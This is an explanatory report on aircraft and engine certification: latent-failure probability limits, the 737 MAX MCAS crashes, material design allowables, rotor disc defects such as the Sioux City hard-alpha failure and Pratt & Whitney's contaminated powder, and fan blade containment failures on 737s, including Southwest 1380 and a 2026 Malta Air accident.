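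The FAA illustrates these limits with a fault tree for a 2.5-hour flight. In one branch, an active failure occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a latent failure, checked for every 1,000 hours, occurs at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The probability of both being present is only 10⁻⁹ per flight. But the latent failure has a 4-in-1,000 chance of being present by the end of the interval, so the design fails the last condition. Checking for it every 250 hours would bring that chance within the limit.

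In another branch, the latent failure has a probability of only 1 in 100,000, and the combined probability is even lower, at 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight. This design is also unacceptable, because the active failure occurs at a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would leave too little protection on an airplane that already had the latent failure.

The standby channel tested every 500 hours exceeds the 1-in-1,000 limit by a factor of five. Testing it every 100 hours would meet that limit, but the average probability of catastrophe would still be 5 × 10⁻⁹. The FAA says the latent probability must be reduced to 1 in 10,000 when the remaining component fails at 10⁻⁵ per hour, which means testing this channel about every ten hours. Airlines would not want mechanics to do that by hand, and the FAA prefers automatic checks, such as a self-test when the system powers up.

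If the assessment relies on a scheduled inspection, the manufacturer may have to make it a certification maintenance requirement, a mandatory task listed in the airplane's airworthiness limitations. Manufacturers already used such tasks, but the FAA's earlier rules did not require them for significant latent failures. EASA had adopted similar limits on latent failures in January 2020. Almost every organisation that commented on the FAA's proposal asked the agency to match the European text more closely, and it did so in most respects.

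### MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). When a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

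A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines one in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. On both flights, one sensor falsely indicated a high angle of attack, and the MCAS software responded as its designers had specified, by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, therefore attribute the crashes to a failure to establish the right safety requirements. They argue that Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a single faulty sensor. They also claim that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its requirements. They list no accidents to support this broad claim, but MCAS fits it.

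Boeing's hazard assessment classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major. MCAS used only one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, which was permissible because section 25.1309 allows a single failure to cause a major condition. The analysis can also be simpler, since the FAA often accepts a qualitative assessment for major conditions. If Boeing had classed the condition as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor, however reliable.

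Boeing based the classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement within about a second and begin to correct it within another three. But in a Boeing simulator in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic, according to the US House of Representatives committee that investigated the crashes. During flight testing, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees but did not raise the hazard class.

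The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined these assumptions in September 2019. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the stabiliser's movement, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause it. On the accident flights the false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to diagnose several apparent problems. The NTSB recommended that Boeing reassess the design, taking all those alerts into account. An international panel convened by the FAA found that the certification documents contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The House committee also criticised the delegation of safety findings to Boeing's own employees.

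Three crews are known to have faced the failure, and two of them crashed. That record is far too poor to support an assessment that relied on pilots to keep a sensor fault from becoming catastrophic. Some pilots and commentators put more of the blame on the crews, who had switches that could cut power to the stabiliser's motor. The crew that landed safely had used those switches, in the Lion Air airplane the day before it crashed. Indonesia's investigators also listed maintenance and crew performance among nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash.

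The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the two sensors and stops operating if they disagree significantly. It activates only once for each high-angle event, and it can't move the stabiliser further than the pilots can counter with the control column.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. As the Act instructed, the FAA's 2024 circular emphasises clear documentation of failure modes and pilot response times. An applicant who relies on the crew to respond to a failure should now verify that the warning will appear and that the pilots will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The applicant should also consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and consider what would happen if the crew responded late or not at all.

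The circular does not solve the underlying problem, because the FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the specialists conclude that pilots will recognise the failure and can correct it without excessive workload, analysts may assume that the pilots will correct it. They can therefore give a sensor a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in a fault tree while assuming that the pilots always respond.

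## Materials: guaranteed strength and hidden defects

Engineers can give a sensor a failure rate because sensors fail often enough to count. Wing spars and engine discs hardly ever break, and many have no backup, so engineers instead work out the highest loads each part will carry and show that its material can withstand them. To do this, they need a strength figure for metal that the mill may not produce for another ten years.

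Three sections of Part 25 govern that figure. Section 25.603 requires materials to conform to approved specifications that ensure the strength assumed in the design. Section 25.605 requires manufacturing methods that produce a consistently sound structure, and section 25.613 sets the statistical standard for the figure.

### Design allowables

Bars of one alloy, even from one mill, break at slightly different loads. A designer who assumed the average strength would overestimate about half of them. The designer must instead use a design allowable, a value set statistically below the average of the tested samples. Section 25.613 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) has two levels, which engineers call A-basis and B-basis:

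- At least 99% of the material exceeds an A-basis value, with 95% confidence. Designers need this level where the load passes through a single member whose failure would cost the component its structural integrity.
- At least 90% of the material exceeds a B-basis value, with 95% confidence. Designers may use this level for redundant structure, in which other members would safely take over the load of one that broke.

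If the strengths follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the formula is:

allowable = mean − k × standard deviation

The factor k depends on the basis and the number of samples. Suppose a laboratory breaks 30 samples and finds a mean strength of 1,000 megapascals (MPa) with a standard deviation of 30 MPa. Standard statistical tables give k as about 3.06 for A-basis and 1.78 for B-basis. The A-basis value is therefore 1,000 − 3.06 × 30, or 908 MPa, and the B-basis value is 947 MPa. The table shows both values for other numbers of samples with the same mean and standard deviation.

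| Samples | k, A-basis | A-basis value (MPa) | k, B-basis | B-basis value (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.981 | 881 | 2.355 | 929 |
| 30 | 3.064 | 908 | 1.777 | 947 |
| 100 | 2.684 | 919 | 1.527 | 954 |
| Unlimited | 2.326 | 930 | 1.282 | 962 |

More testing lets the designer use more of the same metal's strength. The 95% confidence accounts for chance in which bars are tested. If many laboratories each broke 30 bars and did this calculation, about 95% of them would get a value that at least 99% of the material exceeds. The rest would have happened to test unusually strong or uniform bars and set the value too high.

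A laboratory that doubts its strength data follow a bell curve can avoid that assumption by testing more samples. The chance that 299 random samples all come from the strongest 99% of the material is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. The weakest of the 299 can therefore serve as an A-basis value whatever the shape of the distribution. A B-basis value requires only 29 samples.

It is harder to be sure that the samples represent future production. If all 30 bars came from one batch, their standard deviation doesn't measure how much batches differ. Designers must also allow for temperature and moisture where these significantly affect strength in service. The version of section 25.613 reproduced by LegalFix permits a higher value for a "premium selection" of material, but only if the manufacturer tests a specimen of each item before using that item.

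### Handbooks for metals and composites

Most manufacturers don't test every alloy themselves. They look up the strength of metals in *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization* (MMPDS), a handbook that grew out of the US military's MIL-HDBK-5. For an A-basis value calculated with a formula like the one above, MMPDS generally requires at least 100 samples from at least ten production lots, so the 30 bars in the example would not qualify. MMPDS also caps the A-basis value at the minimum strength in the material's purchasing specification, because a mill may lawfully deliver metal that only just meets that minimum.

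Until the early 1990s, Part 25 required applicants to use the values in the military handbooks unless the FAA specifically approved others. The FAA then replaced that requirement with the probabilities and did not specify a statistical method. It later worked with European authorities and industry on a common text, which it proposed in *Revised Requirement for Material Strength Properties and Design Values for Transport Airplanes* (2002).

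Composites have their own handbook, *Composite Materials Handbook-17* (CMH-17). A typical composite consists of carbon fibres in a plastic resin, and the factory makes the material and the part at the same time, by curing the resin under heat and pressure. Two factories can therefore produce laminates of different strength from the same fibre and resin. A manufacturer that wants to use published values has to make and test its own samples to show that its process gives equivalent material. CMH-17's fuller sampling plan for a B-basis value calls for 30 specimens from five different batches. Engineers test some specimens hot and after they have absorbed moisture, because heat and moisture both soften the resin.

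### Why a specification also fixes the process

Section 25.605 requires an approved process specification when a method such as gluing, spot welding or heat treatment needs close control. A metal part's properties depend on how it was made as well as on its chemistry and dimensions. The aluminium alloy 7075, for example, is very strong in the T6 condition, but it can crack slowly under steady tension in a damp environment. A longer heat treatment, T73, reduces strength by roughly a tenth and makes this cracking much less likely. A T6 bracket and a T73 bracket have the same composition and look identical. Forging also affects strength because it aligns the grain of the metal, and a part is usually weaker across the grain than along it.

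Inspectors can test some of these properties on a finished part, but testing most of them would destroy the part. Buyers therefore rely on controls at the mill and forge and on the records that come with the metal. Suppliers have sometimes falsified these records, including those for titanium that reached Boeing and Airbus aircraft.

The FAA's *Manufacturing Processes for Premium Quality Nickel Alloy for Engine Rotating Parts* (2011) covers every stage from storing raw materials through melting and forging to final inspection. The Modification and Replacement Parts Association (MARPA, 2011), which represents makers of replacement parts, saw a gap between this guidance and what its industry was doing. Dennis Piotrowski, a MARPA board member, argued that even an observer stationed full-time at a supplier would not see everything. He wanted buyers to assess the risks and then require suitable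 checks at each stage, including independent laboratory reports and destructive tests. His proposal is sensible, but it depends on the buyer knowing which defects to look for.

Additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, makes process control even more important. In laser powder bed fusion, a machine spreads a thin layer of metal powder, melts the outline of the part into it with a laser, and repeats this thousands of times. Laser power, scanning speed, the age of the powder and the part's orientation in the machine all affect the part's strength. Poor settings leave pores or unmelted powder inside. A test bar printed upright beside the part may differ from a thin wall in it because the wall cooled at a different rate.

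Regulators have not written a separate airworthiness code for printed parts, so the ordinary rules on materials, fabrication and design values apply. SAE publishes separate specifications for printed metals and for the printing process. In its certification memorandum CM-S-008, EASA encourages applicants to discuss their plans with the agency early, and the FAA has drafted a circular on powder bed fusion for engine parts. Repair shops also use printing. Aviation Week's *GKN Bolsters Pratt GTF Specialist Parts Repairs* reports that the supplier GKN Aerospace won long-term contracts from the engine maker Pratt & Whitney to repair engine components this way.

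Design allowables and process specifications together control ordinary variation in a material. They protect much less against a defect that occurs once in hundreds of tonnes of metal, because a few hundred test bars will almost certainly not contain it.

### United Airlines Flight 232

Such a defect is most dangerous in a rotor disc, the heavy wheel that holds a ring of fan, compressor or turbine blades. An engine casing can stop a broken blade, but a casing strong enough to contain the fragments of a large disc that bursts at full speed would be too heavy to fly.

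On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 was flying from Denver to Chicago when the fan disc in its tail engine burst. The disc was a titanium forging weighing about 170 kilograms. The burst disabled all three hydraulic systems, which the pilots needed to move the control surfaces. They steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, where the airplane broke up on landing. Of the 296 people on board, 112 died, one of them a month later.

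The NTSB traced the fracture to a tiny region of hard alpha on the inner surface of the disc. Hard alpha is titanium that has absorbed too much nitrogen or oxygen, usually while hot. It is brittle, and it melts at a higher temperature than the surrounding alloy, so a piece can stay solid in the molten metal. A crack started at this spot early in the disc's life and grew a little on almost every flight.

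Several inspections had failed to find the defect or the crack. At the factory, inspectors had sent ultrasound through the metal and listened for echoes. But hard alpha carries sound much as defect-free titanium does, so it gives a weak echo unless there is a void or crack around it. The NTSB thought the cavity at the origin had probably opened after this inspection, during the final machining or when the factory blasted the surface with small shot to strengthen it. The factory had also etched the disc with acid, which can reveal hard alpha on the surface, but it did this before the final machining, while other metal still covered the defect.

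United had inspected the disc six times during its service, using a fluorescent liquid that seeps into cracks and glows under ultraviolet light. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, the crack was already about 13 millimetres long. Inspectors should have been able to see it, but people who examine hundreds of sound discs do not expect to find a crack in the next one. The NTSB's finding of probable cause therefore named United's inadequate attention to the limits of human inspectors as well as the defect in the metal.

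The mill had melted this titanium twice in a vacuum in 1971. In 1972 the engine's maker, General Electric, began requiring a third melt for such discs, which can dissolve hard alpha that remains after the first two. The industry later also introduced hearth melting, in which the liquid metal flows slowly through a cooled trough before it solidifies. Dense impurities sink to the bottom, and hard alpha has more time to dissolve.

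Manufacturers also improved the ultrasonic test of billets, the solid metal cylinders from which they forge discs, by dividing each billet into zones by depth and focusing a probe on each zone. They set the sensitivity with a test block that contains a drilled hole. The hole is 3/64 of an inch (about 1.2 millimetres) across for billets more than ten inches thick, and 2/64 of an inch for those between five and ten inches thick.

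### Life limits and damage tolerance

The Sioux City disc broke after 15,503 flights, although it was approved for 18,000. Engine discs are life-limited parts, which operators must remove after a fixed number of flights because their failure could be disastrous. Each flight stretches a disc as the engine speeds up and relaxes it as the engine slows down, and after enough of these cycles even sound metal begins to crack. A disc's life limit is the minimum number of flights needed to start a crack about 0.03 inches (0.8 millimetres) long and half as deep.

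This approach, known as safe life, protects against fatigue in sound metal. According to the FAA's *Damage Tolerance for Material Anomalies in Titanium Life-Limited Turbine Engine Rotors* (2023), it rests on the assumption that manufacturers can eliminate abnormal material and manufacturing conditions. That assumption was wrong at Sioux City. A disc that already contains a defect can begin to crack almost at once, so a limit calculated for sound metal does not protect it.

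After the accident, the industry and the FAA developed a calculation of the risk from hard alpha. The FAA (2001) published it as Advisory Circular 33.14-1, and in 2007 the FAA's *Airworthiness Standards; Aircraft Engine Standards for Engine Life-Limited Parts* added damage tolerance to the engine regulations as part of section 33.70. Damage tolerance is the ability of a part to carry its loads with a crack or flaw until an inspection finds it. The 2023 circular updates the data and keeps the method, which works roughly as follows:

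1. Engineers divide the disc into small volumes according to the stress in each.
2. They estimate how likely each volume is to contain hard alpha of various sizes, using a standard distribution based on what mills and inspectors have found.
3. They calculate how many flights a crack from each defect would take to break the disc. They assume that the defect acts as a sharp crack from the first flight and lies at the worst angle to the load.
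4. They estimate how often mechanics will inspect the disc, and how likely an inspection is to find a crack of each size.
5. They add up the risk over the disc's service life and divide by the number of flights.

The calculated risk must not exceed 10⁻⁹ failures per flight for one disc, or 5 × 10⁻⁹ for all the critical titanium rotors in an engine. For a disc with a life of 20,000 flights, the first limit means one failure among 50,000 discs. If one disc in 20,000 had a defect large enough, and in a bad enough place, to break it within that life, the risk without inspections would be 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, which is too high. If inspections caught 70% of the cracks in time, the risk would fall to 0.75 × 10⁻⁹ and the design would pass. The manufacturer could instead redesign the disc, change its material, improve the melting or factory inspection, or retire the disc earlier. It may not use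 the method to extend a disc's life beyond the safe-life limit.

The target resembles the one-in-a-billion limit for catastrophic failure conditions, but the FAA chose it because it was technologically achievable and was expected to cut failures to between a third and a tenth of those in 1990s designs. The number is better for comparing designs than for predicting accidents. To check their software, manufacturers analyse a standard titanium ring, and for the case without inspections the FAA accepts any answer from 1.27 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.93 × 10⁻⁹. One company's accepted answer can therefore be about 50% higher than another's for the same simple part. The target is also valid only with the FAA's standard distribution of defects, so a company that prefers its own data must derive a new target.

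The FAA reported in 2023 that no titanium rotor part had cracked or broken because of hard alpha since 1990. This is strong evidence that the measures as a whole worked, though it can't show how much the calculation contributed beyond cleaner metal and better ultrasound. The FAA has deliberately not lowered its assumed defect rate to match the cleaner metal, to keep a margin for bad years and other kinds of titanium defect.

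In July 1996 one of those other kinds of defect broke a fan hub on a Delta Air Lines MD-88 during take-off at Pensacola, Florida, and fragments killed two passengers. The titanium was sound when it arrived at the factory, but drilling damaged the wall of a hole, and a crack grew from there. The FAA (2009) later extended the method to machined holes. A further FAA circular, *Damage Tolerance of Axial Blade Slot Features in High-Energy Turbine Engine Rotors*, applies it to the slots that hold the blades. Manufacturers can earn credit in the calculation for specified controls on how they cut the slots.

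Data on defects remain weaker for nickel alloys, which withstand the heat of the turbine. In October 2016 a nickel turbine disc burst on an American Airlines Boeing 767 during take-off from Chicago. A fire followed, but everyone escaped. The NTSB found an internal defect that the factory's inspection was unlikely to have detected. Seven years later, the FAA's titanium circular described the data on nickel defects as still under development.

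### Pratt & Whitney's contaminated powder

Many modern turbine discs begin as nickel-alloy powder. The alloys contain so many added elements that a large ingot would separate unevenly as it cooled. According to the FAA's *Fatigue Life of Nickel Powder Rotating Life-Limited Parts* (2023), manufacturers avoid this by spraying the molten alloy into fine droplets, which solidify before the elements separate far. They sieve the powder, press it into a solid at high temperature, and usually forge it into the rough shape of a disc.

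The process introduces defects of its own. Molten metal wears tiny pieces of ceramic off the crucible and nozzle and carries them into the powder. The sieve removes most of the large pieces, but a long, thin one can pass through end first. Any of these inclusions may start a crack if it lies in a highly stressed part of the disc.

Small inclusions are common enough for engineers to measure. In one method, they pull large bars apart, assume that each breaks at its largest inclusion, and use the sizes of those inclusions to estimate statistically how large the worst one in a whole fleet of discs might be. But all the bars together may contain only as much metal as a few discs. The FAA acknowledges that nobody knows what upper limit on size to assume, especially for rare "rogue" inclusions that do not fit the usual pattern.

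In December 2022 a compressor rotor broke apart in a Pratt & Whitney PW1100G engine on an Airbus A320neo, and the crew abandoned the take-off. Pratt & Whitney attributed the failure to a defect in the nickel powder, similar to one it had already seen. In July 2023 its parent, RTX, disclosed that powder from late 2015 to 2021 contained microscopic contaminants that could make discs crack early. Any service life calculated from tests of cleaner powder was therefore too long for these discs.

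Counts of the affected engines differ because they cover different groups. Pratt & Whitney had built more than 3,000 PW1100Gs in the period. It first said that about 1,200 of them needed to be removed for inspection within a year. In September 2023 it added that 600 to 700 more engines than planned would need workshop visits by the end of 2026. It expected an average of 350 aircraft to be grounded from 2024 to 2026. RTX lost $984 million in the third quarter of 2023, according to Defense Daily's *RTX Bounces Back With Strong Third Quarter*.

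Pratt & Whitney could identify the suspect discs because its records linked each one to the powder it was made from. The FAA treats this traceability as a precondition for setting reliable service lives for powder parts. Without it, the company might have had to inspect every disc of the type. But the records did not help it find the contamination before discs had been in service for years.

The recall has lasted longer than the company first planned. BNN Bloomberg's *Airlines get grounded jets flying again, but engine bills linger* (2026) reports that airlines are returning grounded jets to service, but that their costs have been slower to fall. Pratt & Whitney has to divide scarce material between repairs and new engines, which has led to a dispute with Airbus, according to Leeham News (2026). On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, RTX said workshops had overhauled over 35%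 more PW1100Gs than a year earlier, but the number of grounded aircraft stayed roughly level because heavy summer flying sent more engines in for work. RTX expected the number to fall in the fourth quarter. FlightGlobal's *Pratt & Whitney targets end of decade for full GTF recovery* reports that the company expects to clear the groundings among Embraer's E2 jets, which use related engines, by the end of 2026, but that the whole recovery will continue through the end of the decade.

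## Fan and turbine blades: which parts may break, and what must then hold

An engine disc must not burst in flight, because no practical casing could stop the pieces. Part 33, the US code for engines, allows the blades on the disc to break, as long as the casing holds the fragments (called containment) and the engine neither catches fire nor breaks its mounts.

Section 33.75 lists hazardous engine effects, such as the escape of high-energy debris, an uncontrolled fire or the engine separating from the wing. The manufacturer must show that these are extremely remote. A failure whose only effect is lost thrust counts as minor, since an airliner can fly on its remaining engines. A broken blade is therefore hazardous only if it leads to one of the listed effects.

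The section says that nobody can sensibly put a number on the chance of failure for parts such as discs, so it relies instead on the rules for materials, strength and service life. One of these, section 33.27, requires a rotor to survive five minutes of overspeed without bursting, typically at 120% of its maximum permitted speed. Load rises with the square of speed, so at 120% the rotor carries 44% more load than it should ever carry in normal use.

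The difference also affects maintenance. A disc has a fixed retirement age, but a blade that the casing should contain if it breaks generally has none. Airlines repair and reuse these blades for as long as they pass inspection, which saves a lot of money because an engine has hundreds of them. But this practice is safe only if containment protects the airplane as well as the engine. Containment has not always protected the airplane in the case of the CFM56-7B, the engine that powers the generation of Boeing 737s before the MAX.

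### How blades fail

The fan is the large rotor at the front of the engine. Its blades are usually titanium or carbon composite and stay fairly cool, so the main threats are fatigue and impact. On many engines, each blade has a flared root, called the dovetail, which slides into a slot in the disc and carries the whole outward pull of the spinning blade. A blade in a 737-sized engine could weigh 5 kilograms and have its centre of mass half a metre from the shaft. At 5,200 revolutions per minute, it would pull on its root with about 740 kilonewtons, the weight of about 75 tonnes.

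The engine applies that load on every flight and removes it afterwards. Crack growth from these large, infrequent cycles is called low-cycle fatigue, and it may take tens of thousands of flights to break a blade.

Vibration can fatigue a blade much faster. Every blade has natural frequencies, at which it vibrates most easily. If 12 struts disturb the airflow near a rotor, each blade gets 12 pushes per revolution, or 1,000 a second at 5,000 revolutions per minute. A blade with a natural frequency of 1,000 hertz would vibrate more and more strongly, completing ten million cycles in under three hours. Damage from this many cycles is called high-cycle fatigue. Blades can also flutter, which happens when their own motion changes the airflow in a way that strengthens the vibration.

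A bird or a stone can break a blade outright, but a small nick may matter more. Stress concentrates at the nick, so vibration that an undamaged blade would tolerate indefinitely can start a crack there.

Turbine blades sit behind the combustor, often in gas hotter than the melting point of their nickel alloy. They survive because cooler air from the compressor flows through passages inside them and over their surface. The hot gas still oxidises the metal, so manufacturers coat the blades with materials that form a protective layer of aluminium oxide. Once the coating wears away, oxidation thins the walls and the remaining metal carries more stress.

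The other problem in the turbine is creep, the slow, permanent stretching of hot metal under a steady load. A creeping blade may rub against the casing or eventually break. In ordinary metal, much of the damage occurs at the boundaries between grains, so manufacturers cast many turbine blades as single crystals, which have no grain boundaries.

### How temperature shortens creep life

Creep is very sensitive to temperature. Engineers often estimate its effect with a relation that F. R. Larson and James Miller of General Electric published in 1952. For a given stress, it treats this quantity as constant:

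T(20 + log t)

T is the metal's temperature in kelvins, t is the time to failure in hours, and the logarithm is to base 10. Suppose a blade lasts 10,000 hours at 1,250 K. The logarithm of 10,000 is 4, so the constant is 1,250 × 24, or 30,000. At 1,265 K:

20 + log t = 30,000 ÷ 1,265 = 23.715

t = 10^3.715 ≈ 5,200 hours

A rise of 15 K, just over 1%, cuts the blade's life almost in half. A partly blocked cooling passage could easily raise the temperature that much. Running 15 K cooler would nearly double the life, to about 19,600 hours. This is one reason airlines take off with less than full thrust when the runway is long enough.

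The relation also lets a laboratory predict years of creep from short tests at higher temperatures. The constant of 20 is an approximation that suits many alloys, but engineers should fit it to data for the alloy in question. The blade in the example would last about 6,000 hours at 1,265 K if the constant were 15, and about 4,500 hours if it were 25.

### The vibration survey and the endurance run

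Before the FAA certifies an engine, the manufacturer must test it against most of these threats. Section 33.83 requires a vibration survey, in which engineers typically attach strain gauges to the blades and run the engine from its lowest speed to 103% of the highest speed it is permitted to sustain for two minutes or longer. If stress is still climbing towards a peak at the top of that range, they must extend the range by up to two percentage points. They must also consider distorted airflow into the inlet and the conditions that could cause flutter.

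To pass, the manufacturer must show that the combined vibratory and steady stress stays below the material's endurance limit, the level below which repeated loading should not cause failure. It must allow for variation in the material and justify the remaining margin for each part. If some speeds produce too much stress, it can restrict engine operation at those speeds. It must also evaluate faults such as an unbalanced rotor or a blocked fuel nozzle, and show that the resulting vibration would not be hazardous.

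The endurance run required by section 33.87 lasts 150 hours. For an ordinary airliner engine, it consists of 25 six-hour sequences, which include 18.75 hours at take-off power and 45 hours at maximum continuous power. Testers hold the engine at its speed and temperature limits for long periods, which an airline would rarely do. Afterwards they take it apart, and every part must still conform to the design and be fit to go back into an engine.

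The endurance run tests an engine's margins severely, but it is a poor guide to how long the blades will last. At 1,250 K, the example blade would use only 1.5% of its creep life in 150 hours. The metal would have to be at about 1,353 K to use all of it in that time. The run also includes only about 300 accelerations from idle to take-off power, while a fan blade may make more than 30,000 flights. Manufacturers therefore rely on material data, calculation and in-service inspections to cover slow damage.

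### Bird ingestion

Section 33.76 has separate tests for a large single bird and for flocks. In the large-bird test, engineers run the engine at take-off power and fire the bird at 200 knots into the most critical exposed part of the fan. The bird weighs between 1.85 and 3.65 kilograms, depending on the size of the inlet. Nobody may move the throttle for 15 seconds after the impact. The impact may wreck the engine but must not cause a hazardous effect.

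In the medium-flock test, several birds weighing up to 1.15 kilograms each enter the engine within about a second. The engine must then run for 20 minutes through a set schedule of throttle changes without a sustained thrust loss of more than 25%. Engines with the largest inlets must also pass a test with a heavier flocking bird, after which they must retain at least half their thrust.

In 2023, after birds had disabled both engines of the US Airways flight that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009, the FAA also added a test that simulates a medium bird entering the engine's core during climb. The CFM56-7B predates all these figures. The FAA certified it in 1996 under an earlier version of the bird requirements, and introduced section 33.76 in 2000.

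### Releasing a blade on purpose

In the containment test under section 33.94, engineers cut through the most critical fan or compressor blade at its root, usually with an explosive charge, while the engine runs at its maximum permissible speed. The engine must contain the damage without catching fire, and its mounting attachments must not fail. It must also keep running for at least 15 seconds, unless the damage shuts it down.

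The manufacturer must do the same for the most critical turbine blade, but it may substitute an equivalent analysis for whichever of the two engine tests would produce the smaller imbalance. In practice, the fan test is hard to avoid because a fan blade is so large.

The 5-kilogram blade gives an idea of the energy involved. At 5,200 revolutions per minute, or 545 radians per second, its centre of mass moves at 0.5 × 545, or about 272 metres per second:

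kinetic energy = ½ × 5 × 272² ≈ 185,000 joules

That is as much energy as a 1.5-tonne car has at about 57 kilometres per hour, and the casing must absorb it within a small area. Nothing now balances the 740-kilonewton pull of the blade on the opposite side of the disc, so the rotor shakes the engine violently as it slows.

If a 150-kilogram disc with 24 such blades broke into thirds, each piece, with its eight blades, would have roughly 1.8 million joules of energy, about ten times as much as a single blade.

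The fan casing is a strong ring around the blades. In front of it is the inlet cowl, which guides air into the fan, and around it are the fan cowls, the hinged panels that mechanics open for maintenance. The cowls are much lighter structures. On the 737 they are part of Boeing's design, so they fall under the airplane rules in Part 25, whereas CFM International, a joint company of GE Aerospace and Safran, holds the engine approval under Part 33. Section 33.19 requires the engine maker to define the energy and paths of any blade fragments that end up outside the casings, but the blade-release test doesn't have to show that the airplane's cowls survive.

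### Southwest Airlines Flight 1380

An accident in August 2016 had already exposed this weakness. A fan blade on a Southwest Airlines 737-700 broke at its root over Florida. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*, the fragments travelled forward from the fan casing and badly damaged the inlet. Debris pierced the fuselage and the cabin lost pressure, but nobody was hurt.

On 17 April 2018 the same thing happened to another Southwest 737-700, on its way from New York to Dallas. This time part of the fan cowl struck the fuselage beside a cabin window. The window came out, and the passenger next to it was partly pulled through the opening and died. The crew landed in Philadelphia.

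The NTSB found a low-cycle fatigue crack in the dovetail of one blade, on the convex side near the leading edge. The blade had made more than 32,000 flights. Normal operation had put its dovetail under more stress than the designers expected, so the first assumption to fail was a calculated load. The crack was probably already there when the blades were overhauled in 2012, according to *The FAA Wants to Look Deeper Into the 737NG's Fan Blades* (de Vries, 2026). Inspectors at that overhaul used fluorescent penetrant, the same kind of test that United had relied on before the Sioux City accident.

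The fan casing worked as intended, and the blade did not go through it. But the blade struck near the bottom of the casing, a position critical for the cowl. The casing flexed and passed the load into the fan cowl. The cowl's latches and the structure around them gave way, and the airflow tore parts of the cowl off.

The original tests and analysis had not identified this position as critical. A blade-release test sends one blade into one part of the casing to show that the engine contains the damage. Testing one position may be enough if the casing is equally strong all the way round, but the cowl's strength varies because it has hinges, latches and fittings in particular places. More detailed computer modelling, done only after the accident, showed how much the point of impact mattered.

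In 2019 the NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing to find the critical positions and redesign the fan cowl on all 737s of this generation. It also recommended changing Parts 25 and 33 to require engine and airplane makers to analyse these impacts together. This second recommendation addresses a general problem that is not confined to CFM engines. Aviation Week's *Fan Blade Fatigue Evidence In United 777 Engine Failure* reports that when a blade broke on a United Airlines Boeing 777 near Denver in 2021, the fan casing of its Pratt & Whitney engine held, but the inlet, cowling and airframe were damaged.

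### Inspecting the blades

Redesigning a cowl takes years, so in the meantime regulators concentrated on finding cracked blades. This work had begun before anyone died. After the first reported failure, CFM issued inspection instructions, EASA ordered a one-time inspection of certain blades, and the FAA proposed one in 2017. The FAA had not finalized its proposal when Flight 1380 took off.

Within days of the accident the FAA (2018) sent operators an emergency directive. It covered engines with at least 30,000 cycles, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) (a cycle is in effect one flight). Further directives followed quickly:

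| Date of FAA action | Blades or engines covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Engines with 30,000 cycles or more | One ultrasonic inspection |
| May 2018 | All CFM56-7B engines | First inspection generally by 20,000 cycles, then every 3,000 |
| October 2018 | The same | Repeat interval cut to 1,600 cycles |
| December 2018 | The same | First inspection generally by 17,000 cycles |
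| July 2026 (proposal) | The same | Same intervals, larger area of each blade |

The December directive, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; CFM International S.A. Turbofan Engines* (2018), applied to 3,716 engines on US-registered airplanes. Mechanics must inspect both sides of each dovetail with ultrasound or an eddy current probe, which induces currents in the metal and detects how a crack disturbs them. The FAA estimated the labour at two hours, or $170, per engine. Because airlines move blades between engines, a replacement blade must either have fewer than 17,000 cycles or have passed an inspection within the last 1,600 cycles.

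The shorter interval gives mechanics more chances to find a slow-growing crack. Suppose a crack takes 4,800 flights to grow from a detectable size to failure, and each inspection finds 90% of such cracks. Inspections every 3,000 flights might allow only one chance, and one crack in ten would then escape. Inspections every 1,600 flights would normally allow three chances, and only one crack in a thousand would escape all three.

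That calculation assumes the inspections are independent. If the probe never passes over the part of the dovetail where the crack lies, three inspections will miss it just as one would. The calculation also assumes cracks grow slowly, flight by flight.

The FAA ordered the cowl changes only in 2025, in three directives that took effect that April. Boston 25 News (2026) reports that airlines have until July 2028, more than ten years after Flight 1380, to complete the main modifications. The changes include replacing certain fasteners and spacers that attach the inlet, adding an external reinforcing plate to the fan cowl, and adding extra brackets to the exhaust nozzle. On airplanes without these changes, safety after a blade failure depends heavily on where the debris happens to go.

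### The Malta Air accident

On 10 July 2026, a 737-800 that Malta Air was flying for its parent company, Ryanair, lost a fan blade while climbing out of Thessaloniki, Greece, with 155 people on board. Fragments smashed the window at row 11 and pierced the skin of the lower fuselage where it joins the right wing. A passenger went partly through the broken window before others pulled him back. He was seriously injured, but the airplane landed safely.

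Greece delegated the investigation to the NTSB, which published its findings so far in *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026). The broken blade had fractured through its dovetail. About 37% of the fracture surface was fairly smooth with a curved boundary, which is consistent with fatigue. The crack had started on the concave side near the trailing edge, unlike the crack in Flight 1380's blade, which was on the convex side near the leading edge.

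Mechanics had inspected the engine's blades with ultrasound on 24 May, 253 cycles before the accident, so the airline was well within the 1,600-cycle limit. They found nothing then or in November 2025.

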